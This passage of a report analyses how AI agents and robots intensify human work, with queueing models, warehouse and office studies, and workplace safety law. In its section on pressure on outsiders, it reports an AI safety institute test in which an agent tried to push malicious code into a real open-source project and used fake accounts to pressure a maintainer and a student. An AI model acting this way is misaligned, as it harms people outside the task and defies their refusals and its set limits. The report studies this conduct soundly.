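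Targets mostly determine how much work reaches a person in an hour. Coordination also affects how that work is spaced. Several coding agents may finish together when a shared test ends, or a blocked aisle may clear and release a row of robots at once. In the table, the reviewer stays the same while the amount and spacing of the work vary. The "unbroken stretch" is how long the reviewer works, on average, before the queue is empty.

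| How items arrive | 8 an hour: average wait | 8 an hour: unbroken stretch | 9.5 an hour: average wait | 9.5 an hour: unbroken stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 10 min | 16 min | 55 min | 1 hour |
| One at a time, at random | 24 min | 30 min | 114 min | 2 hours |
| In groups of four, at random | 69 min | 2 hours | almost 5 hours | 8 hours |

A reviewer who receives eight items an hour in groups of four works the same two-hour stretches without a pause as one who receives 9.5 an hour one at a time. Badly timed deliveries can therefore remove a person's regular pauses as effectively as raising the workload by almost a fifth.

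However, spacing doesn't change the total. In every version of the 8-an-hour case, the reviewer handles the same number of items and has an average of 12 free minutes an hour. Which cause matters more therefore depends on the harm. Someone who gets tired from concentrating for hours without a break would probably benefit from better spacing. Amazon's Project Elderwand, by contrast, estimated lower-back strain from the number of items in a shift, and spreading the same items more evenly wouldn't lower that number.

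### When the picker leads the robot

In some warehouses, robots travel the aisles with a picker, and the employer can choose whether the picker or the robot leads and sets the pace. *In control or under control?* (Pasparakis, De Vries and De Koster, 2026) studies this choice. A picker who leads has more control over when to move on.

Letting the person lead appears to raise output. *Robots, With Humans in Tow, Are More Productive* (2024), an article in the trade magazine MH&L, reports on an experiment described in Harvard Business Review in which person-led picking was 8.3% more productive than robot-led picking. The researchers concluded that giving people a little choice in their tasks, along with well-designed interfaces, can make the whole system more productive.

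This result weakens the main business objection to giving pickers control, that they would use it to slow down. But it doesn't show that they were under less strain. A picker who handles 200 items an hour when following a robot would handle about 217 when leading one, which means about 17 more reaches an hour. If the employer then raises the target to 217, the picker has to keep up a pace that used to be voluntary.

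A full comparison would also need to cover errors, tiredness and whether people want to stay in the job. Pasparakis, De Vries and De Koster (2023), in *Assessing the impact of human–robot collaborative order picking systems on warehouse workers*, say that human factors are under-researched in this area, even though warehouses find it increasingly hard to recruit and keep staff. Much of the planning research still ranks arrangements by output. For example, Ghorashi Khalilabadi, Roy and de Koster (2025), in *Picking the best bot*, compare two policies for pairing pickers with mobile robots, with the goal of improving throughput.

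*Together, we travel* (Klumpp, 2023) found that collaborative robots in a working warehouse reduced the time for picking tasks by up to 33.57%, depending on the weight of the products, how close together the picks were and how far people had to travel. At that maximum, a one-minute task takes about 40 seconds. The employer can let the picker rest for the other 20 seconds, or raise the picking target by half, which leaves no time to rest.

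### Staffing that changes every three minutes

Staffing software changes how many people are there to do the queued work. Amazon's Full Facility Load Balancing tool rechecks staffing about every three minutes. Shopifreaks, relaying internal documents that Business Insider saw, reports that the tool's pilot covers loading packages into outbound carts. Amazon hoped to bring the tool to all its robotic fulfilment centres in North America during 2026.

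The projected savings come to about $28 per hour saved, which looks like the cost of an hour's labour. The tool's value in the documents is therefore based on the paid hours it removes. Amazon says the projections came from hypothetical models, not real productivity, and that the tool simply gives managers information faster.

Removing paid hours isn't necessarily harmful. In some of those hours, people in one area may have nothing to do while colleagues in another can't keep up, and moving someone across would help the second group. But a real surplus is hard to tell from an ordinary pause. In the waiting-line model, a person who gets 8 items an hour is free 20% of the time, so software that checks 20 times an hour would find that person free at four checks, on average. If it treated each of these moments as spare capacity, it would remove the slack that lets people recover from the next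 rush.

Managers have similarly complained that Amazon's automated staffing software misses what is happening on the floor and overreacts to brief slowdowns, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026). Amazon's older AutoFlow program had the same fault when it was new, and it refreshed only every 15 minutes.

Many managers resisted the software's staffing controls. *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* (Fadilpasic, 2026) summarises a later Business Insider report in which managers found "loopholes" to add staff hours and asked their superiors to turn the controls off. Some said the software didn't account for urgency and pulled workers out of areas that needed extra hands. They said they were worried about productivity in their own areas, so their resistance doesn't show that they were acting to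 protect workers' backs. Still, keeping an extra person at a busy station also gives everyone there a little more time.

Amazon has some reason to limit overrides, since nobody can tell whether a staffing system works if managers keep overriding it, and the overrides apparently kept this one from working properly. The company concluded that recommendations alone wouldn't change managers' behaviour. In its July plans, it set "hard enforcement" with fewer manual interventions as the goal for 2026. That would be hard to reconcile with its assurance a month earlier that managers stay in charge, and it would weaken the only check by people who can see the floor.

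The pressure here comes from both the executives, who chose the goal of fewer paid hours, and the software, which pursues it by moving people from place to place. The same software would be less of a problem with a gentler goal, such as leaving people where they are unless an area has had spare capacity for half an hour. The reports contain no figures on injuries or fatigue, so they can't show how much harm the reshuffling does.

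### Office staff who set their own pace

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied a US technology company with about 200 employees from April to December 2025. The company imposed neither robots nor AI targets, and it paid for AI tools without requiring anyone to use them. The researchers observed staff in person two days a week, tracked internal messages and held more than 40 long interviews. Harvard Business Review published the early findings in February 2026, and they also appear in the American Association for Physician Leadership's *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*.

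Staff worked faster, took on more kinds of work and spread it over more of the day. Product managers and designers started writing code, which left engineers with more to check. Engineers coached colleagues who were using AI to write code and finished changes those colleagues had left incomplete. They often did this informally, in chat threads or brief conversations at someone's desk, so a manager who counted only formal code reviews would have missed a good part of the load.

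People also lost their pauses, much as pickers did when robots took over the walking. They sent prompts at lunch, in meetings and while files loaded, and some sent a "quick last prompt" before leaving their desks so the AI could work while they were away. Several later realised that their breaks had become less restful. Others ran several agents at once and kept switching between their own task and the agents' output.

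Neither coordination nor targets easily explains the pressure on these workers. No orchestrator was sending them work they hadn't initiated, and for the most part nobody ordered them to go faster. Expectations rose because everyone could see how much their colleagues were now getting done. Ranganathan and Ye describe a cycle in which AI speeds up a task, people come to expect that speed, and they rely on AI even more to keep up. The expected speed then works much like a target, even though no manager has to set it.

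Ye told Laura Counts in an interview for the university that the biggest surprise was the contrast between how people felt in the moment and how they felt over days. While they were prompting and experimenting, people talked about momentum and greater ability. When they looked back over their work as a whole, some said they felt busier, more stretched or less able to switch off. Researchers who asked people only how they felt during a task could therefore find that AI was improving work and miss the strain that built up over weeks.

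In *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, the developer Simon Willison (2026) recognised this intensification from his own work with language models and called the productivity boost exhausting.

The study is still in progress, covers one company, and has no comparison group without AI. Only some of the staff supervised several agents. The study gives a good account of how work can intensify, but doesn't show how often or by how much. The "brain fry" survey was much larger, but it didn't measure how badly people were affected either.

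There is also some evidence of relief. The staff in Ranganathan and Ye's study valued quick feedback and depended less on colleagues for help. Fadilpasic cites a 2026 survey by Section, an AI consulting firm, in which 40% of ordinary employees reported no time savings from AI, so up to 60% may have saved some. But saving time only relieves people if the time isn't filled with more work. One engineer in the Berkeley study had expected to work less and ended up working "the same amount or even more".

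Efforts to keep people in control can also add to their workload. The designers and developers whom Vishwarupe and colleagues interviewed often narrowed a model's task or added review steps so that people remained visibly in charge. Narrowing the task may spare the reviewer some work, but an extra step takes time on every item. If it adds one minute to a six-minute review, the reviewer can handle about 8.6 items an hour instead of 10. If 8 items still arrive each hour, the average wait rises from 24 minutes to 98. A team that adds a review step should also reduce what the agents send, or the reviewer will have good reason to rush that step.

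### Pressure on someone outside the team

An agent can pressure a person through fake accounts as well as through pace. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave agents a difficult cybersecurity challenge. AISI had deliberately left them with internet access and turned off some of the usual safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes one agent that tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure a maintainer to accept it.

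 The maintainer, the person who decides which changes go into the software, refused. AISI found no resulting harm in the real world.

Sinan Can Demir, a bystander and computer science student in Texas, also came under pressure after he posted a public warning about the code. OODA Loop's *How a Texas student blew the whistle* recounts that two apparent users replied, arguing in detail that he was wrong, but he stood his ground.

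AISI ran the challenge 122 times with several models and found unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of them to its Claude Mythos 5 model, which took part in 43 runs. The test conditions were unusual, so these figures don't show how common such behaviour is in ordinary use. In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) treated the incident partly as a failure of alignment, meaning that the model didn't reliably act as intended or respect its limits.

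Neither the maintainer nor Demir worked with the agents, had a target to meet or knew that an AI was involved. The pressure came from an agent pursuing a goal that a person's refusal had blocked. Preventing this takes a rule that agents must accept a person's refusal, and monitoring that can stop them if they don't. A limit on workload would not have helped. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and has since said it will add some.

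### Caps, control, recovery time and pauses

The waiting-line model gives a rough comparison of two simple limits for ordinary pace pressure. The first restricts how many items agents may send per hour. The second caps work in progress, so agents stop producing whenever the reviewer has a set number of open items, including the one under review.

| Arrangement | Items finished per hour | Average wait | Reviewer's free time per hour |
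|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, agents send 9.5 an hour | 9.5 | 114 min | 3 min |
| Agents may send 8 an hour | 8.0 | 24 min | 12 min |
| At most four open items, agents can produce 9.5 an hour | 7.8 | 9 min | 13 min |
| At most four open items, agents can produce 20 an hour | 9.7 | 14 min | 2 min |

With moderately fast agents, the cap on open items gives the reviewer about as much free time as the hourly limit does, and items wait less than half as long. With faster agents, the queue stays short but refills almost as soon as the reviewer clears a space, so the free time disappears. A team that relies on such a cap could therefore lose its pauses as its agents get faster, even if nobody changes a rule.

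Another approach is to put recovery time into the objective that the software optimises. A designer could subtract a penalty, c, for each open item from the number of items finished per hour. The best rate is then

a = s − √(c × s)

For a reviewer who can handle 10 items an hour, a penalty of 0.025 gives 9.5 items an hour and a penalty of 0.4 gives 8. Choosing the penalty in effect sets the target, so the choice deserves the same scrutiny as a target. A simpler rule would require 12 minutes of free time an hour. This also gives 8 items, and a worker or safety officer can understand it without algebra.

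Workers may not rest during time recorded as free. The staff Ranganathan and Ye observed filled their pauses with more prompts. This is also evidence against relying on worker control alone, because these staff already decided when to start each task and their work still intensified. In a warehouse, a button that calls the next pod would do little to help a picker whose hourly target stayed the same. Control probably helps most where the employer has first set a reasonable workload.

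Unlike an ordinary break, a right to pause the flow stops the agents as well as the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer who can handle 10 items an hour rests for ten minutes while the agents keep working. If items arrive at 8 an hour, the extra backlog takes about 40 minutes to clear. At 9.5 an hour it takes more than three hours, so people on the busiest teams take the longest to catch up and have the strongest reason to skip the break. If the agents stop too, there is no extra backlog. The employer would also have to leave the pause out of any average speed it calculates.

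Ranganathan and Ye recommend short pauses before major decisions and what they call sequencing, which includes grouping non-urgent notifications and holding updates until a natural break in the work. A group of updates is much less likely to do harm if it waits until the reviewer has finished something. The groups of four in the model lead to longer unbroken stretches, but they arrive at random, and the model leaves out the harm interruptions cause. The researchers expect that such pauses wouldn't slow work overall. This is plausible, but they observed how people worked and didn't test the remedies.

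For a team that has to choose now, a guaranteed amount of free time seems the best starting point, because it still works when the agents get faster. A right to pause would cover days when the reviewer is unwell or the items are unusually hard. A cap on open items also helps if deliveries tend to bunch.

### A trial that separates coordination from targets

Researchers could separate the two causes by varying each independently. Agents would deliver the same amount of work either whenever it was ready or at even intervals. Managers would either keep the usual target in force or neither display nor enforce one. Every participant would work under all four combinations, in random order, for at least a week each.

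Agents have to send the same amount throughout. Otherwise, an apparent benefit of even spacing might come from a lighter workload, which simply adding a gap between pods would not rule out. The researchers would take the same measurements as in the proposed trial of a safety lead, and also record the longest stretch without a pause.

Suppose, with invented figures, that people rate their tiredness at the end of a shift from 0 to 10.

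| | Usual target | No enforced target |
|---|---|---|
| Work arrives when ready | 7 | 4 |
| Work arrives evenly | 6 | 4 |

Here, removing the target lowers tiredness by 2 or 3 points. Spacing work evenly lowers it by 1 point with the target and not at all without it. The target would then be the main cause of tiredness, and coordination would matter only when people were racing to keep up. If spacing work evenly instead lowered tiredness by 3 points with or without a target, the employer could reduce tiredness a lot by changing only the software.

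In a warehouse, the researchers should assign schedules to whole floors rather than single stations, because pods that the software holds back from one picker may go to the next. In offices, they should also give some teams a shared display of everyone's output and compare them with teams that have none, because staff in the Berkeley study felt pressure from seeing how much their colleagues produced. The researchers should also ask about tiredness during tasks and at the end of each week, in case people enjoy the work hour by hour but are worn out by Friday.

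## Who is answerable in law

Safety law determines whom a regulator can compel to change whatever wears pickers out. Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies each control part of the system.

Suppose a warehouse installs an update to its fleet manager that shortens the gaps between pods. At one station the flow rises from 60 to 75 pods an hour. The picker takes four items from each pod on average, so the work rises from 240 to 300 items an hour, or from one every 15 seconds to one every 12. The official target stays at 240, but the shift manager's screen shows the queue of waiting pods, and the picker speeds up to clear it. Ten weeks later the picker has an inflamed shoulder tendon.

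Four companies were involved. One made the robots, an integrator set up the floor and the stations, a software supplier wrote the update, and the employer installed it. The supplier knew the update would raise the flow but had never seen the warehouse's injury records. The employer had those records but may not have read the release notes.

### Why duties fall on people and organisations

The new settings in the fleet manager produced the extra pods, but a program can't be a duty holder. It has no money to pay a fine or compensate anyone, and the threat of a penalty won't make it more careful. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day have the status of "electronic persons", but the European Commission didn't take up the idea.

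Unlike an AI agent, a company has assets, directors whom a prosecutor can charge, and staff who can change how it works, so the law can hold it to a duty even though it isn't human. If the law let an AI agent carry the duty, an employer could hand its obligations to a program that no penalty would affect. An AI agent designated as safety lead therefore has much the same legal standing as a guard rail. The employer chose it as a safeguard, and if it fails, a regulator will ask whether the employer was right to rely on it.

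Legal systems differ in how they assign safety duties when several businesses share control. Under the Work Health and Safety Act 2011 in New South Wales, several businesses can owe the same duty at once. Each must meet it as far as its actual influence allows, and none can contract out of it. The general duty in US federal law applies only to employers, so a firm that only writes fleet software owes no duty under it to another company's pickers. The European Union has separate laws for machine manufacturers and employers. A software update that makes the work harder without making any machine more dangerous to touch may be covered by neither.

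### The New South Wales Act

The law that comes closest to the picker's case is the Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act, which the parliament of New South Wales, Australia, passed in February 2026. According to the law firm Hamilton Locke's *NSW Parliament passes WHS Digital Work System Duty*, it was the first Australian safety law to address digital work systems directly. It followed reports, especially from app-based work, that companies were using software to allocate excessive work.

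The Act amends the 2011 law, which places duties on a "person conducting a business or undertaking", usually a company. The phrase is broader than "employer" because it includes businesses that direct contractors or agency staff.

NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". Fleet-management software, a staffing tool and an orchestrator would all qualify. Legislators deleted the word "software" from an earlier draft to avoid covering email and messaging, according to law firm Mallesons' *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws*. The change may have little effect, because an email program that sorts messages also runs on algorithms.

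The Act adds a line to the primary duty of care in section 19. A business must ensure, "so far as is reasonably practicable", that its use of digital work systems doesn't put workers' health and safety at risk. A new section 21A applies the same standard to the allocation of work by such a system and lists four risks that the business must consider. The examples in the table don't come from the Act.

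| Risk to consider under section 21A | At a picking station | In an office |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive or unreasonable workloads | Pods arrive faster than the picker can safely handle | Agents send more code changes than a reviewer can check |
| Excessive or unreasonable metrics | A scan rate that counts toilet breaks as lost time | A ranking of staff by how much agent output they approve |
| Excessive or unreasonable monitoring or surveillance | An alert for every pause between scans | Constant recording of a reviewer's screen |
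| Unlawful discrimination | Software that gives older workers fewer shifts | Software that steers work away from a disabled employee |

A business must *consider* the four risks and must also *ensure*, as far as practicable, that allocated work doesn't endanger a worker. An employer that thought about the workload but changed nothing would meet the first requirement and could still breach the second. The regulator's summary, in SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines*, mentions only the duty to consider, which makes section 21A sound weaker than it is.

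The Act doesn't set a maximum number of items per hour or define an excessive workload. Much will depend on what is reasonably practicable. Under the 2011 law, courts must weigh how likely and severe the harm is, what the business knew or ought to have known, and what it could have done about it. Cost is an excuse only if it is grossly disproportionate to the risk. An employer whose own staff had calculated a safe limit, as Amazon's Project Elderwand team did, would struggle to argue that it didn't know. The maximum fine for a company in the most serious category of breach is A$11,150,183, according to Hamilton Locke.

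The new duties appear not to be in force as of early December 2026. According to SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*, the Act received assent on 18 February 2026, and only the provisions on preparing guidelines started then. The rest needs a proclamation. SafeWork NSW says the start date must be at least a month after it publishes the guidelines, which must first go through public consultation. But the law firm Holding Redlich reads the Act as allowing the duties to start without the guidelines, though they would still need a proclamation.

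In the meantime, the picker still has some protection. *New WHS duties for digital work systems in NSW*, from the state Law Society's LSJ, says the existing primary duty has always required businesses to keep workers safe as far as practicable, and that section 21A makes clear the duty covers digital systems.

### The dispute over union access

Business groups mostly objected to a different part of the Act. In New South Wales, union officials with a safety permit can enter a workplace to investigate a suspected breach. The Act lets them require "reasonable assistance" to access and inspect a digital work system relevant to that breach. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to A$66,770.

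The Business Council of Australia warned in *NSW Government gives unions new digital power to access every workplace* that unions could get into internal emails, payroll, health records and customer databases. Business NSW argued in *Heavy‑handed AI rules set to slug NSW business* (2026) that only government inspectors should have the power, and that the state shouldn't depart from nationally consistent safety laws. The opposition parties have promised to repeal the changes if they win the next state election, due in March 2027.

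The government replied that the Act keeps the existing privacy safeguards and the penalties for misusing inspection powers. The NSW Government's *Putting Safety First in the Digital Age* also cites more than 366 incidents involving food delivery riders, seven of them fatal. Those figures show that riders face danger, but not how often an algorithm contributed to it. Late amendments gave businesses at least 48 hours' notice and delayed the access power until guidelines are in place.

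According to SafeWork NSW, permit holders could already inspect any work system, including a digital one, so the change only adds the employer's help. It is therefore smaller than the Business Council suggests, but it isn't trivial, because an official walking past can see a missing guard but not the rule that decides when pods leave storage. The privacy concern is reasonable for a rostering program that holds medical details but much weaker for a log of pod arrivals at one station, and guidelines could distinguish between the two.

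The other main objection is that the Act is unnecessary because the primary duty already covered digital systems. The government partly agrees, since the state treasurer said the aim was to "put beyond doubt" that the existing framework applied. If the objection is right, employers would have much the same duty of care after a repeal, which would mainly remove the list of risks and the help with inspections.

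National law may eventually cover the same subject as the New South Wales provisions. ACTU's *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026), a statement from Australia's union federation, reports that an October review of the country's model safety laws called for a national AI strategy covering how work is allocated and how intense it is. If new model laws do cover the subject, the minister must review the New South Wales provisions against them.

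### Federal law in the United States

The United States has no federal standard for repetitive work. OSHA issued one in November 2000, and Congress repealed it four months later. Since then, the agency has relied on the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which requires employers to keep workplaces "free from recognized hazards" that cause or are likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

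To cite an employer for a dangerous pick rate under the general duty clause, OSHA has to prove that a hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause serious harm, and that a feasible remedy was available. Each of these is open to argument when the hazard is a speed that some people tolerate for years. A missing machine guard is easier to prove where a rule requires one, because an inspector can point to the rule and to the machine.

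In January 2023, OSHA cited Amazon under the general duty clause for ergonomic hazards at warehouses in Florida, Illinois and New York. OSHA's *Federal safety inspections at three Amazon warehouse facilities find company exposed workers* (2023) called this the agency's largest enforcement effort on ergonomics. Doug Parker, then head of OSHA, said Amazon's processes were "designed for speed", according to WorkCompCentral's *OSHA Hits Amazon With Sweep of Inspections, Citations*. That August, inspectors reported similar hazards at a site in New Jersey, according to OSHA's *Federal inspectors again find ergonomic hazards, inadequate medical care* (2023). Amazon said it would appeal the January citations, and told BTPM (2023) that they didn't "reflect the reality of safety at our sites".

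The two sides settled in December 2024. Amazon agreed to pay $145,000 and to apply ergonomic measures across its warehouses under federal jurisdiction. The payment is tiny for a company of that size, so the settlement's value to workers is in the measures, which cover far more sites than the citations did. Because the case settled, it set no precedent on whether a pick rate can be a recognised hazard.

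### Washington State's failed citations

Washington State enforces its own safety law, and its Department of Labor and Industries issued Amazon four citations over repetitive motions and fast work at warehouses in DuPont, Kent and Sumner. Stephen Pfeifer, a judge at the state's Board of Industrial Insurance Appeals, heard the case over a year and threw out all four in July 2024. Amazon told Insurance Journal (2024) that the judge had found too little evidence that its pace of work was hazardous.

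According to Washington Retail Association's *Judge clears Amazon in high-profile warehouse safety probe* (2024), Pfeifer's reasons included finding Amazon's safety programmes robust and seeing no substantial link between the high injury rates and specific jobs. The association represents retailers, but its account is consistent with the outcome. Bend Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024) reports that the full board upheld the decision that October and that the department planned to take the case to a superior court, which could retry it on the same record.

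Pfeifer's reasons concern the state's proof, so pace could still break the law. A regulator that shows a warehouse has many injuries and fast targets can still lose if it can't connect a particular job at a particular speed to the harm. The imaginary picker's case might be easier to prove, because an update changed the flow at a known station on a known date and the software would have logged it.

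### Quota laws and the New York investigation

Several states have tried to avoid this problem by regulating quotas directly. California's law, in force since 2022, requires warehouse employers to give workers their quotas in writing. It also bans quotas that stop people from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules. Jobs & Hire's *Amazon Busted with Over 59,000 Labor Law Violations* (2024) lists similar laws in New York, Washington and Minnesota.

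California fined Amazon nearly $6 million in 2024 for 59,000 violations of warehouse worker safety rules, or about $100 each. Labor Commissioner Lilia García-Brower said her agency had contacted more than 1,000 employers and given those in breach a chance to correct their practices, but that Amazon "declined to engage", according to KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules*. Amazon says it has no fixed quotas and compares people with their colleagues. García-Brower called that "exactly the kind of system" the law was meant to prevent.

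A failure to disclose is much easier to prove than an injury, which helps explain why California could impose a large fine where Washington lost. But a disclosure rule protects the picker less. California's law defines a quota as a required speed or amount of work that an employee can be punished for missing. In the example, the target stayed at 240 and only the flow of pods changed. Unless managers disciplined people who let the pods queue, the employer could say that it had changed no quota and had nothing to disclose.

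New York has gone further. Its Warehouse Worker Protection Act, a quota law, took effect in June 2023 after its sponsors cited injury rates at Amazon's warehouses across the state, according to Newsday. A second law, the Warehouse Worker Injury Reduction Act of 2024, requires employers to evaluate jobs for the risk of strain injuries and to reduce that risk. That requirement would apply to a faster flow of pods even if no one called it a quota.

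In early November 2026 the state's labour department opened an investigation into Amazon's practices at JFK8, a Staten Island warehouse with about 6,000 workers. *After Injuries, Amazon Union Members Win a State Investigation into Their Warehouse* (2026), an article from the Open Society Foundations, reports that workers accuse Amazon of sidestepping one of the two laws and ignoring the other. The foundation funds the union's campaign, and the opening of an investigation does not establish that Amazon broke either law.

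One of the workers, Wajdy Bzezi, repeatedly grabbed items from a metal shelf and developed trigger finger, in which a tendon sticks and the finger locks. Bzezi couldn't work for nearly a year and a half and lost two apartments. If the investigators can get scan and staffing data for jobs like his, they may be able to link the job to the injury, which Washington could not do.

### The European Union

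The Framework Directive of 1989 is the oldest relevant EU law and may be the most useful to the picker. It makes employers responsible for safety in every aspect of work, even when they hire outside experts. It also requires them to adapt work to the individual, partly to relieve monotonous work and "work at a predetermined work-rate". Like the other general duties, those in the directive set no numerical limits.

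The Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, covers makers. Like the Directive, it requires them to avoid letting the machine set the pace of work. This duty concerns design, so it fits later updates poorly. Someone who substantially modifies a machine takes on the maker's obligations, and under the regulation the modification can be digital. But the maker must not have planned the change, and the change must create a risk that calls for new guards or for measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. The second condition excludes an update whose only new risk is physical strain, such as a sore shoulder.

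Whether the AI Act applies depends on how the fleet manager chooses a station. The Act classes as high-risk any AI system meant to allocate tasks based on people's individual behaviour or traits, or to monitor and evaluate their performance. That would probably include a program that learned who picks fastest and sent them more pods, but probably not one that treats every station alike. For a high-risk system, the employer would have to inform workers before using it, monitor how it runs and assign competent people to oversee it. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so they may not bind the employer yet.

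The Platform Work Directive has the most direct rule on the pace of work. It bans platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making in any way that puts "undue pressure on platform workers". As Hamilton Locke explains, platforms must also evaluate the risks of these systems, including ergonomic and psychological ones, and introduce protective measures. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It covers only digital labour platforms, such as delivery apps, so it does not protect a picker on a warehouse's ordinary payroll. It might protect a picker who took the shift through a platform.

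Under privacy law, regulators can also penalize an employer for how it monitors workers' pace, even if nobody has been injured. Hamilton Locke notes that France fined Amazon €32 million in late 2023 for excessive surveillance, including a system that generated alerts about workers' speed and breaks.

### Who owed what to the picker

The table applies each regime to the fleet update.

| Law | What the employer owed | What the software supplier owed | Hardest point |
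|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales, existing duty | A safe workload, as far as reasonably practicable | Possibly a share, if it influenced or directed the work | What the employer ought to have known |
| New South Wales, section 21A once in force | The same for work that software allocates, plus considering the four risks | The same, if it uses the system in its own business | What counts as "excessive" |
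| US general duty clause | Removal of a recognised hazard, if feasible | Nothing | That this pace was a recognised hazard |
| California's quota law | Written notice of quotas, and none that prevent breaks or safe work | Nothing | Whether a faster flow is a quota |
| New York's injury reduction law | An evaluation of the job for strain, and action on the results | Nothing | Whether the evaluation covered the new flow |
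| EU Framework Directive | Work adapted to the person, with less machine pacing | Nothing | How much adaptation is enough |

The employer is the main duty holder in every row. Holding Redlich makes the same point about New South Wales, where a business stays responsible for safety risks even if an "upstream" algorithm allocates the work.

The employer's best defence is that it installed what looked like a routine update and didn't know the flow would rise. That might work for the first few days, but the scan data would soon show a 25% jump in output at the station, and by the tenth week an employer that tracks every scan could hardly claim not to have noticed. FoodProcessing's *WHS guidelines released on risks of AI in the workplace* also reported in July 2026 on national guidance from Safe Work Australia, which warns that changing existing AI at work may introduce or change safety risks.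 An employer that installs fleet updates without a new risk assessment is ignoring that advice. An employer could also require the supplier, by contract, to announce any change in flow and reverse it on request.

The main gap is that most of these laws place no duty on the supplier, which knew the flow would rise and could have added a limit. SafeWork NSW, the New South Wales regulator, says the primary duty extends to workers whose activities a business influences or directs. A supplier that ran the fleet manager as a live service and adjusted the flow daily might owe that duty, but one that only sold the program probably wouldn't. The robot maker and the integrator owed even less here, because the robots moved as designed and nobody had altered the station.

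A regulator can act on exposure to a risk before anyone gets hurt, so in principle it could have intervened in week two. Once a worker is hurt, workers' compensation in most US states pays for the injury regardless of fault, and in return the worker generally can't sue the employer for negligence. The picker could still try to sue the supplier, which is an odd result because only the employer has the preventive duty.

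European law is moving towards making suppliers pay as well. A new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. But the picker would have to show that the update was defective, and it may not count as defective if it speeds up deliveries as its buyers wanted.

### Elish on misplaced blame

People don't always blame whoever holds the legal duty. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that blame for a failure in an automated system tends to land on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator absorbs blame that would otherwise fall on the technology and the organisation behind it.

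Elish's examples include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. At the plant, an indicator light misled operators into thinking a stuck valve had closed. On the aircraft, the autopilot disconnected and handed control to pilots who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude. Public accounts of both focused on the humans' mistakes. These case studies show how blame can shift, but not how often it does.

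The picker's case only partly fits the argument. An employer could say that the picker reached badly, didn't use the step stool or waited too long to report the pain. Workers in New South Wales do have a duty to take reasonable care of themselves. But that duty doesn't cancel the employer's, and the picker's mistakes mostly don't affect payment because compensation doesn't depend on fault. The picker also had no control over the pods, not even formal control, which makes it hard to present the injury as an operator's error.

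The shift manager is a better candidate, because someone who could have overridden the software but was told by superiors to leave it alone has formal control and little real power. Amazon's managers were in that position with AutoFlow. The minister, Sophie Cotsis, said when she introduced the final version of the New South Wales bill to the lower house that "managers are responsible for the human impact" of tasks they delegate to an algorithm. But the Act puts the duty on the business, and the 2011 law requires the business's senior officers to exercise due diligence, so a shift manager shouldn't carry the duty alone. The person an employer appoints under the AI Act to oversee a high-risk system could face the same problem, as could an office reviewer who has approved 40 code changes in a day and missed a fault in one.

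The picker is more likely to be blamed through the tracking software than in court. If a sore shoulder slows the picker to 180 items an hour, the system records a missed target of 240 and may issue a warning, but the picker's record doesn't show the update that raised the flow to 300. To prevent this, an employer could check for recent changes to the work at that station before any warning goes out.

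## How to test a mixed team for human safety

An employer that installs an update on a fleet of robots needs to know whether the people working beside them are still safe. Safety law often requires a risk assessment but rarely explains how to measure the effect of a whole team of agents on one person. Each current method covers only part of the problem.

### Conformity tests

A conformity test checks one machine against a standard. It can show that a robot brakes in time or that its arm stays under a force limit, and another laboratory can repeat it and get the same result. But the robots in the imaginary picker's warehouse would have passed before and after the update, because only the time between pods had changed.

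Some researchers test several machines at once. In *Safe Human Robot Navigation in Warehouse Scenario*, Farrell, Li and colleagues (2025) had robots avoid obstacles, including pedestrians, and varied the number of robots, their speed and the number of obstacles. A test like this could reveal that a controller works for two robots but not for six, though it covers only physical contact.

### What one site's injury record can show

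Injury records measure actual harm, whatever caused it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026) gives the standard US formula:

rate = injuries and illnesses × 200,000 / hours worked

A hundred people each working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks work a total of 200,000 hours, so the result is a rate per 100 full-time workers. Dividing by hours worked accounts for overtime and part-time staff.

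US warehousing had 4.5 injuries per 100 full-time workers in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Warehousing and Storage*. Of these, 1.4 led to days away from work and 2.5 led to a move to other or lighter duties. At that rate, a site with 200 full-time workers has 9 injuries a year.

Suppose the site installs new fleet software and has fewer injuries the next year. If the software made no difference, each injury was equally likely to happen in either year. With 9 injuries in the first year and 2 in the second, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 6.5% of the time, compared with about 2% for 9 and 1. By the usual 5% convention, the site could rule out luck only if injuries fell from 9 to 1 or fewer.

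| Full-time workers | Injuries in first year | Second-year count that would show a fall | Second-year count that would show a rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | None, not even zero | 8 |
| 200 | 9 | 1 (−89%) | 21 (+133%) |
| 1,400 | 63 | 41 (−35%) | 89 (+41%) |
| 14,000, across ten sites | 630 | 561 (−11%) | 703 (+12%) |

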